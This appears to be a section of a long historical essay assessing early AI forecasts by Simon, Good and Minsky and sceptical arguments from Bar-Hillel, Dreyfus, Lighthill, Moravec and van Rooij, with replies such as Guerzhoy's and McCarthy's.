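No computer had discovered and proved an important new theorem by 1967. The Logic Theorist had worked on theorems that were decades old. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, but they devised the proof themselves and used a computer to check a very large number of cases. A better candidate is the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, which a program written by William McCune proved in 1996. The program found the proof without help, but a person had proposed the statement, and few mathematicians outside the subject would call it important.

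Recent systems have come much closer to what Simon and Newell predicted. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain four-by-four tables of numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. That year, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is a contest for school pupils whose setters already know the answers, so this was evidence of skill at proof, not discovery. By 2026, language models were also proving results that no one had proved before. People now argue about how important these results are, how much credit belongs to those who chose the problems, and how far to trust long proofs that nobody has checked. If the Robbins conjecture counts, Simon and Newell's prediction came true 29 years late. If the machine must also find the statement,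 and mathematicians must call it important, the prediction was nearly sixty years late at best.

The prediction about music is hard to grade because Simon named no critics and no standard. He had some evidence for it, since the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing counterpoint in the style of Palestrina, and a "competent judge" had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting. Nothing by 1967 had won general praise from critics. In the 1990s, some listeners mistook pieces by the composer David Cope's program for real Bach, though Cope chose which pieces to present. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counted only the chess prediction as fulfilled, because hardly anyone seemed to listen to computer music. Programs such as Suno now turn a written request into a finished song, and some of these songs have large audiences.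 Simon's prediction was about critics, however, and they are still divided.

The fourth prediction had clearly failed by 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where one might have expected the new psychology to catch on early, and found that it was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, and 56 of those hours went on debugging and maintenance. Even at Carnegie, most of the younger psychologists Simon tried to recruit "did not become believers", in his words. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the theory only once they had their own computers, from the late 1970s, and Simon found this explanation convincing.

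From then on, many psychologists who studied memory and reasoning described the mind as a processor of information. If any theory that mentions stores, codes and limited capacity counts as a qualitative statement about programs, Simon's prediction was roughly right for this branch of psychology, though about ten years too early. But he had written "most theories in psychology", and theories of personality, prejudice or grief rarely take such a form even now.

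In an email to the philosopher William Rapaport, Simon (1998) still called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". They were a good list of things that computers would eventually do, but Simon had predicted them within ten years, and all four missed that deadline.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found the sentence in its original context, a discussion of which jobs people would still hold, and doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like HLMI.

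In that passage, Simon relied on the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which each worker does the job they are relatively best at, even if another worker is better at everything. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or tidy two gardens in an hour, while a person can process five invoices or tidy one garden. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to tidy one garden it could process 50 invoices, while the person could process only five. The person should therefore do the gardening.

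Simon expected people to keep the work that required dealing flexibly with rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. He thought they would do rather less of an organisation's daily work and rather more maintenance of the system that did it.

The context changes the forecast, but less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do everything, so it isn't evidence that Simon expected some work to be beyond machines. His sentence begins with "Technologically" and, taken literally, still describes AGI and more, since it includes physical labour. It falls short of HLMI because he did not claim that machines would do all this work more cheaply than people. By 1980, machines were nowhere near able to do all the work people could do, so the forecast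 failed on either reading. Simon was more accurate about which jobs people would keep, since rough ground and varied physical work have remained difficult for machines.

### Good's lizard

Simon and Newell had started with logic and chess, which educated adults find hard. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, thought the main difficulty was instead to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts.

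Good argued in 1962, as Muehlhauser quotes him, that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors had human form for only about a million of them. That is about 0.03% of the time if life is 3.5 billion years old. Good inferred that most of the work was in building a lizard. Engineers could then probably build a baby "at many times the expense", and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively. Good estimated the cost at $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), which is about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

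His predicted dates changed over the next few years. In 1965 he introduced the term "ultraintelligent machine" for a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.

| Year written | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979 (range 1972–1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | The whole sequence from lizard to explosion | 1978 | 16 |
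| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 ± 10 | 24 |

The descriptions differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the central predicted date became sixteen years later over the eight years of research after 1962. No such machine existed by 2004, the latest date in the last row.

None of the dates follows from the argument about the lizard, which gives only the relative size of the steps. Good called the 1978 date a guess. The argument also uses the time evolution took to measure how hard something is for engineers, but much of that time went on cells, digestion and reproduction, which a computer does not need. Engineers, unlike evolution, could also skip the lizard. By 1962 computers could already play draughts, and the language models of the 2020s wrote essays and computer programs without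 first acquiring a lizard's ability to catch a fly. Good was right that the lizard's skills are harder than they look, but wrong to assume they had to come first. His guess that a larger machine of a similar kind would be much more intelligent has held up better, at least for language models.

### Minsky's forecasts and the IBM 704

Minsky made two forecasts in his own name. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He died in 2016, before any machine had done so, but because he had said only that machines "may", the forecast was not strictly wrong. In 1967 he was more definite, and was convinced that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would be beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation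 is 25 to 30 years, the forecast was for some time between 1992 and 1997. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

In the 1961 panel discussion, Minsky thought it possible, although he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas". The 704 was a mid-1950s computer that carried out its instructions one after another. Minsky did not think much faster machines were clearly necessary, and the same view appears in Turing's 1950 paper and the Dartmouth proposal.

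A 704 did roughly 12,000 arithmetic operations a second. Meta, which developed the language model LLaMa-3.1-405B, reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it. With unlimited memory, a 704 would take

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 3 × 10^21 seconds,

or about 100 trillion years. This rules out one method, the one that has so far come closest to general intelligence. It does not prove that no program could make a 704 intelligent, and no experiment could easily prove that. Minsky's claim is therefore safe from refutation, but it was of little use to anybody trying to set a date, because it rested on a program that nobody had written or knew how to write.

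John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, made much the same complaint at the time. Minsky had offered to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. "These are nice bets," Pierce replied, "but how long do we have to wait?" McCarthy told Pierce that his picture of computing was static, but did not persuade him either.

Forecasts of general AI within a generation were common among the field's leaders, but other well-informed people were more cautious. In 1963, Shannon expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but he thought machines more intelligent than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that a study group for the US Air Force did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before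 1980. He hoped that people and computers would work closely together for about fifteen years before then, but said the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was already attacking the whole programme. Computer scientists surveyed in 1972 gave widely varying answers.

### The quotation in Life

The most extreme forecast of the period was attributed to Minsky, who may never have made it. In November 1970, Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and soon after have incalculable powers. The quotation has long been repeated,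 and Armstrong and colleagues cite the article as their example of a claim that AI was imminent.

Minsky denied having said it. According to histories of the field by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, he protested as soon as the article appeared and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said the quotation was "made up". Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. He said Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, although Raphael's team had been changing computers during the visit and had shown Darrach nothing.

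Darrach's article is unreliable on easily checked points. He misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, whereas Crevier says the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

Darrach, however, presented the quotation as something Minsky had told him directly. He also wrote that he had checked the forecast with other researchers, many of whom thought it somewhat wishful and suggested fifteen years instead. Minsky had published a very optimistic forecast only three years earlier, so some version of the remark would be in character. Minsky's later account is hard to verify. In the 1997 interview he said that around 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser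 could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. Muehlhauser also asked in 2016 whether anyone still had a copy of the rebuttal.

The denials and the errors make the quotation too doubtful to count as Minsky's forecast. It is also much more extreme than anything he is known to have published, since three to eight years is a small fraction of a generation. It is fairer to judge him by his 1967 statement, which does not depend on Life's reporting and proved wrong.

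## The first evidence that the problems were harder, 1960 to 1973

The optimists of the 1950s mostly tested their programs on proofs, puzzles and board games, where little depended on the result. But the United States government wanted to read Soviet science and was paying for results, so translation became one of the first everyday human skills that researchers tried to program on a large scale.

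### Machine translation

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the researchers had chosen the sentences in advance. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

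In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. A logician, he had started working full-time on machine translation at MIT in 1951, before almost anyone else. His best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short passage about a boy called John who finds the toy box he has been looking for. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. English readers choose the enclosure, usually without noticing the ambiguity, because they know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. A translator working into German has to choose between *Stift*, the writing tool, and *Laufstall*, the enclosure.

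Grammar does not help, because the sentence has the same structure on both readings. Nearby words help only a little. A rule that "pen" means an enclosure whenever "toy" appears nearby would translate this sentence correctly but mistranslate "The pen was in the toy box". The translator needs to know roughly how big things are.

Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving the machine an encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary "utterly chimerical". He thought the number of facts people know was in a sense infinite, since they can work out new ones whenever they need them. Few encyclopaedias mention, for example, that toy boxes are smaller than playpens. Claude Shannon reached a milder conclusion in a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes. He thought first-rate translation would require computers to have "some primitive notion" of meaning, and that this step was formidable and might take some time.

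In 1964 the agencies paying for the research asked for an independent review. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait, chaired the resulting Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. The committee reported in 1966 that no one had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. It defined machine translation as producing a useful text without human translation or editing. The systems in use relied on people to correct their output, and the committee judged these systems slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. It also found no shortage of translators. It recommended paying for basic research in linguistics and for tools to help translators. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation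 projects.

The committee's finding about quality held up longer than its finding about cost, which was specific to a time when typists had to punch Russian text onto cards before a computer could read it. Machines were useful for translating narrow kinds of text, such as Canadian weather forecasts starting in the late 1970s, but free online translation of ordinary text became common only around 2000 and was often clumsy for another fifteen years.

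Language models now translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly. His example is so famous that it is probably in their training data, but they also translate most new sentences of the same kind correctly. So Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that no machine could have it. He pictured people supplying the facts, whereas language models acquire them, or something that serves the same purpose, from very large amounts of text.

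### Shannon and Pierce in 1961

Shannon had already raised a more general doubt in the 1961 panel discussion at which McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade Pierce. He described a friend's chart that ranked computer scientists by how close they thought computers were to thinking, with those who saw a computer as a glorified slide rule at one end. The friend had put Shannon slightly towards the other end, so he was not hostile to the idea of intelligent machines.

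Shannon accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, if the brain is a machine, but he attached two conditions. The computer would need enough time or computing power, because a machine that imitates another usually runs much more slowly than the original. More important, in his view, somebody would first have to describe the brain exactly and in full detail. Nobody could do this, he said, because "We do not know the circuitry in detail", or even how the individual components work.

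Shannon then suggested that the computers of the day might be the wrong kind for recognising patterns or translating. They did one small operation at a time, and one faulty connection usually caused an error. In the brain, a large fraction of the nerve cells are active at once, and many can fail without a breakdown. He imagined a machine in which each function was spread across a group of components, so that no single component had a job that was easy to describe. He warned that such a machine might be very hard to invent. But he thought that if people solved the theoretical problem within a few years, the hardware would probably be available, because components were about to become much smaller.

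Shannon reversed the usual argument from computing power, because he expected the computers to be ready on time and the ideas to take longer. He described the eventual design well. In a modern neural network, engineers can rarely say what any single parameter does, and the network often still works after they delete many of them. But they did not need a different type of computer, because they simulate the network with ordinary digital arithmetic. That simulation is very slow for the reason Shannon gave, and he was too optimistic about hardware, since the simulation only became practical with chips far faster than those of the 1960s.

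He also thought that even with ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the neurons in a brain (the modern estimate is 86 billion), nobody would know how to connect them. This is still largely true of the brain, but it no longer stops engineers, because a training procedure sets the strengths of a network's connections automatically. Turing's child machine had relied on the same idea.

Pierce, who began by admitting that he was no expert on computers, made a simpler objection based on what programs had done so far. Minsky answered that the IBM 704 was solving problems an order of magnitude harder than it had two or three years earlier. Pierce replied that it was easy to talk about future events that nobody could rule out. Minsky was right about the recent progress, but he had not shown that the same methods would lead to general intelligence, and Pierce was right to ask for a date.

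### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, argued that early progress in AI did not imply eventual success. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1965. He reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that in each field an impressive early result was followed by confident forecasts and then much slower progress. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

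The first-step fallacy is the assumption that success with a simple version of a problem is the first step towards solving the full version. Dreyfus later used this name and credited it to Bar-Hillel. Someone climbing a tree to reach the moon can report steady progress until they get to the top. Early success may be a first step, but one needs a separate reason to think so, such as evidence that the method keeps working as the problem gets larger.

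Dreyfus thought he knew why the methods would stop working. He named three human abilities that he believed programs lacked:

- **Fringe consciousness** is awareness of things outside the focus of attention. A chess player who was thinking aloud for Newell and Simon noticed that a rook was undefended and only then started to work through moves. Dreyfus said that the player had zeroed in on the rook, while a program could only count out possible moves.
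- **Telling the essential from the inessential** lets a person who is trying to get a sofa through a door ignore the colour of the sofa. A program has to test each feature for relevance unless a programmer has already removed the irrelevant ones.
- **Tolerance of ambiguity** is the ability to understand something well enough for the purpose without first making it precise. "Stay near me" means one distance to a toddler in a crowd and quite another to a friend on a hike.

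Dreyfus also divided intelligent activity into four kinds. He thought computers could handle rote learning and simple formal problems, such as noughts and crosses. He thought complex formal problems, such as chess, and informal activities, such as translation, required the three human abilities. He concluded that major progress on these would require an entirely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example.

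Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents, but after reading Dreyfus's original work he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". The programs of the time applied explicit rules to symbols. Whoever listed the relevant differences for the General Problem Solver had already separated the essential from the inessential. Dreyfus had a better argument than some other sceptics. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube had claimed that Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, ruled out intelligent machines. Muehlhauser objects that Taube never explained why the theorem would rule out intelligence in a machine but not in a brain.

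Dreyfus's wider claim about computers has held up badly. Muehlhauser notes that he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time. Deep Blue played championship chess on digital hardware mainly by counting out, so chess did not require fringe consciousness. Language models, which also run on digital hardware, deal with ambiguity and relevance fairly well. Every step they take follows an exact rule, but the rules are for multiplying and adding numbers, not for reasoning about boxes or pens. Dreyfus may have been right that people could never write down their background knowledge as rules, but a computer can apparently acquire much of that knowledge without anybody doing so.

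A defender of Dreyfus could answer that he also thought human understanding depends on having a body, goals and a culture, and that language models have only learned from the writings of people who have these. This fairly describes his later view, but it makes his claim harder to test, because it no longer implies that a machine without a body must fail at any particular task.

Many of Dreyfus's critics at the time responded with more anger than care. Simon called the paper "garbage" and resented its appearance under RAND's name. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, dismissed a third of it as gossip and said that Dreyfus had taken every quotation out of context. Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a program called Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. The game proved little, since Dreyfus was a weak player and had only reported how badly programs then played. Muehlhauser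 found that AI researchers rarely responded to the argument itself and, when they did, often misrepresented it in ways a reader can detect by checking the original.

McCarthy's more substantial reply was that a machine might represent all of people's knowledge as symbols, even if people do not store it that way. Dreyfus had no proof that this was impossible, but nobody came close to doing it in the following decades.

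### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids and an outsider to AI, to assess the field. In his report, published the next year, he wrote that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Whereas Dreyfus had focused on what programs lacked, Lighthill gave a mathematical reason for the slow progress. He attributed much of the disappointment to researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion.

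A combinatorial explosion is the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a search must examine as a problem gets larger. Lighthill was mainly concerned with programs that draw on a large store of knowledge. Suppose a program stores 1,000 facts and has to find the right combination to answer a question. If the answer depends on two facts, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and searching them all is easy. If it depends on ten, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 combinations, and each fact added to the store makes the search longer.

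The count is simpler in chess, because looking one move further ahead, by either side, multiplies the number of positions by about 35. The table assumes a computer that examines 1,000 positions a second and takes no shortcuts.

| Moves ahead | Positions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About 1 second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 3 weeks |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 71 years |
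| 10 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 87,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further ahead in the same time, one for each side. If computers double in speed every two years, each additional move takes

2 × log₂(35) ≈ 10 years.

Searching a complete game of 80 moves would mean examining 35^80, or about 10^123, positions. Shannon had published a similar estimate, 10^120, in 1950. No future computer will search that many, so anyone who assumed that machines had to search exhaustively would have concluded that they could never play perfect chess.

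AI researchers already knew this, and Newell, Shaw and Simon had given the Logic Theorist heuristics to avoid an exhaustive search. The disagreement was about whether heuristics would keep the search manageable on larger problems. Lighthill thought they worked only when programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the subject, which left little hope for a general method. The evidence available in 1973 supported him. In 1968, McCarthy had bet the Scottish chess champion David Levy that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and McCarthy lost.

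McCarthy debated Lighthill on British television in 1973 and published a review of the report the following year. He objected mainly to how Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, the study of the brain, and an attempt to link the two by building robots, which Lighthill considered a failure. McCarthy replied that AI was a subject in its own right, the study of how to solve problems and achieve goals, whether an animal or a machine does it. He thought Lighthill had judged AI by how well it served automation and the study of the brain.

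The objection is reasonable, but it does not explain the lack of results. McCarthy himself conceded that too many researchers had the "look ma, no hands" disease. They got a computer to do something for the first time and published the fact without identifying the mechanism that made it work. His complaint was close to Dreyfus's, because without knowing the mechanism, nobody could tell whether the success would extend to harder problems.

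The combinatorial explosion rules out perfect chess by exhaustive search, but a program only has to play better than its opponent, who cannot search the whole game either. Deep Blue later needed to look only a dozen or so moves ahead in most positions. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues more generally that arguments from complexity against AI leave out extra resources and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. In 1973 the explosion was a good reason to expect slow progress, because methods that worked on small problems did fail on larger ones, but it was not a good reason to expect that no method would ever work.

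Danny Hillis, later a designer of supercomputers, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the problems were looking more difficult", and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only demonstrations. Muehlhauser found that historians disagree about how badly funding suffered. Some say Lighthill's report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. But Nils Nilsson dated a boom in the field from about 1975, when the promise of practical applications kept money coming in. The historians agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard general AI would be.

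### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a well-known explanation of why early researchers had misjudged the difficulty. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is the general observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa.

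Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. He thought natural selection had been improving the parts of the brain that sense and move for about a billion years, whereas abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find walking easier than algebra because their brains are much better adapted to it, but an engineer has to reproduce those adaptations, which makes walking harder to build into a machine. In 1986 Minsky made the related point that people are least aware of what their minds do best.

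These are two claims, and the second is much weaker than the first:

1. How much effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.
2. How long a skill has been evolving is a good guide.

The first is enough to explain the mistake of the 1950s. Researchers saw that computers could prove theorems, a skill that took educated adults years to learn, and inferred that recognising a cup would be simple. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later said they had taken intelligence to be whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging.

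Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging whether a picture is bright or dark, but researchers don't discuss them because they are dull. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or which songs will be hits, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. That leaves tasks that are easy only for people or only for computers, so a survey of famous AI problems will show an inverse relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for computers, even if none exists among tasks in general.

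His objection undermines the paradox as a way of predicting what machines will do next. It is less damaging to the paradox as an explanation of past mistakes, because the optimists had assumed that tasks harder for people are also harder for machines, which is wrong even if the two kinds of difficulty are merely unrelated. Erdil (2024) gives a version closer to this in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, saying that a task's difficulty for humans is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they could not match people at outlining every cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

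Moravec's claim about evolution does not fit what has happened since. Animals have been able to see for more than 500 million years, and people have been writing for about 5,000. By his reasoning, machines should have learned to write essays long before they could recognise objects. But object recognition improved greatly around 2012, when researchers began to train large neural networks on graphics chips, and programs that could write a coherent essay on almost any subject came several years later. Language models have also learned to hold a conversation, which people find effortless, and to solve competition mathematics, which most people find very hard, so the effort a task takes people would not have predicted the order of progress either.

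Robots fit the paradox better. Narayanan, writing in January 2026, still counted playing football among the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and treated robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers as a question for the future. He warns against relying on the pattern even for robots, because vision was the standard example until it suddenly stopped being one. Driving also depends on perception and movement, and self-driving cars now carry passengers on public roads after more than fifteen years of testing. The supply of data may explain the difference as well as evolution does. The internet contains vast amounts of text and photographs to learn from, but almost no record of what a hand feels and does when it folds a shirt.

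Narayanan instead distinguishes closed domains, which have a complete set of rules, from open ones, which do not. Chess and symbolic logic are closed, but translation is open because any fact about the world may matter, as it did for the toy box. This distinction explains the record of the 1950s and 1960s better than evolution does, because the early successes were nearly all in closed domains and the methods failed when researchers applied them elsewhere. Narayanan also thinks superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. The mathematical results of 2026 count against a strong version of that view, but they are weaker evidence about law or government, where, as he says, an AI cannot get quick and accurate feedback on millions of its arguments.

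### A proof that learning is intractable

Most of these critics argued from examples, so a new method could always prove them wrong. A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence if it covered the right machines. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that certain simple neural networks could not perform some elementary tasks. According to the textbook that Muehlhauser cites, funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing. The proofs were correct, but they did not apply to networks with more layers, which later succeeded.

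Iris van Rooij and her colleagues made the far broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that no practical method can learn human-like intelligence from examples of human behaviour. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, which a computer finishes almost instantly, while a method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, too many for any computer to finish in practice.

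Their proof depends on a class of problems called NP, whose solutions are easy to check. In sudoku, an example from Quanta Magazine (2023), a completed grid is quick to check, but finding the solution seems to require trying many possibilities. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Almost all experts believe that NP-hard problems have no fast method, though nobody has proved it.

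The proof imagines an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and the ways people behave in them. The data contain no errors, she may use any method of learning, and she knows that a suitable program exists. She must find a program no longer than some limit K that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

probability of a human-like choice ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

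|B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that people might show in situation s, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice has a 1% chance of being human-like, and the program only has to do a little better than that. The engineer needs only a non-negligible chance of producing such a program. Van Rooij and her colleagues made the task this easy so that the real one would be at least as hard.

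They then connected it to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. In that problem, one receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The question is which. Suppose that the engineer had a fast method of learning. One could use it to answer Hirahara's question as follows:

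1. Give the method the strings as if they were situations, and the labels as if they were behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, answer that a perfect one exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

This would quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so the engineer's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations.

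Guerzhoy (2024) replied within weeks in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, arguing that the error is in the first step. The engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the strings in Hirahara's problem can follow almost any pattern, including ones that no human behaviour follows. A method that learns from people might fail on those strings and still do everything the engineer wants. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

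Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks machines can already do. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, and conclude that no machine can learn to label them. Machines learned to do so in 2012. One could even conclude that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The mistake is like inferring that a newspaper Sudoku must be hard because solving grids of every possible size is NP-hard.

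This objection defeats the proof as it stands. The proof requires the engineer to handle patterns that people never produce, which makes the task harder than the real one. The result is therefore not a minimum for the difficulty of the real task, although van Rooij and her colleagues present it as one because they gave the engineer perfect data and an easy target.

Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to repairing the proof. Somebody would have to define human behaviour mathematically, which nobody knows how to do. They would also have to account for methods that suit a particular kind of data, as networks designed for images suit photographs. Finally, they might try to find some part of human behaviour that no machine can learn, but the easy examples are uninteresting. If a person encrypts messages with a secret random key, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the result from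 the messages alone. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

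## The dispute over whether computing power was the limit, from 1976

AI researchers who agreed by the mid-1970s that their problem was hard still disagreed about what would help. John McCarthy thought the field lacked ideas, while Hans Moravec, one of his graduate students at Stanford, thought it lacked computing power.

Moravec had reached this view through his own work. He was trying to steer a vehicle around obstacles using pictures from a television camera, and his program needed several minutes for each picture. He often had to wait hours, while the program processed tens of pictures, to tell whether a change had helped. Some of his best ideas would have made the program ten or a hundred times slower, so he could not reasonably try them. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) complained that researchers had swept the shortage of computing power "under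 the rug", partly because they feared losing funding if they admitted it.

### A millionfold gap

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec made two comparisons between the brain and the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories.

The first was through vision. The eye delivers about ten images a second, each of about a million points. A thin layer of nerve cells can apply one simple operation to a whole image, such as subtracting the average brightness around each point, and Moravec took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as such a layer. The brain would then apply 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 of these operations every second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one, so the brain was ahead by a factor of

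10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

He reduced this to 100,000 because a computer could skip the parts of a picture that did not matter.

Moravec's second method treated each of 40 billion nerve cells as a switch that could change a thousand times a second. That gives 4 × 10^13 bits a second, against at most 10^7 for a PDP-10, and Moravec put the ratio at about a million. He rounded generously in both methods, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. By 1998 he no longer thought counting nerve-cell switching was a very useful way to measure computation.

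Moravec expected the gap to close in about ten years. In 1976, $1,000 bought a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, and a million dollars bought a thousand such machines. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and then another tenfold. By about 1986, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s.

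He had less to say about the programs. He compared AI with flight, which is very hard with a weak engine and easy with a strong one: "With enough power anything will fly." He said powerful computers would let researchers test rival schemes and would help write the programs. In the 1978 version he asked readers to suppose that software "keeps pace" with hardware, which is the nothing-else premise. On that supposition, machines that think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years.

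### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy answered within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even on computers a billion times as powerful, which was a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought existing computers, with good enough programs, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

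McCarthy's best point used Moravec's own figures. Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a test. If seeing a picture takes a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 should finish in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the laboratory's newer machine in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. With the right program, he could have shown a computer seeing a picture, however slowly, but nobody knew which thousand operations to run.

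The test proves that a program was missing, but it may have been missing because computers were slow. Trying a thousand programs at 44 hours each takes five years of uninterrupted computing. McCarthy allowed for this possibility when he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase. Moravec conceded in *ripples and puddles* that existing hardware might seem to be enough for reasoning, but he called the idea "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

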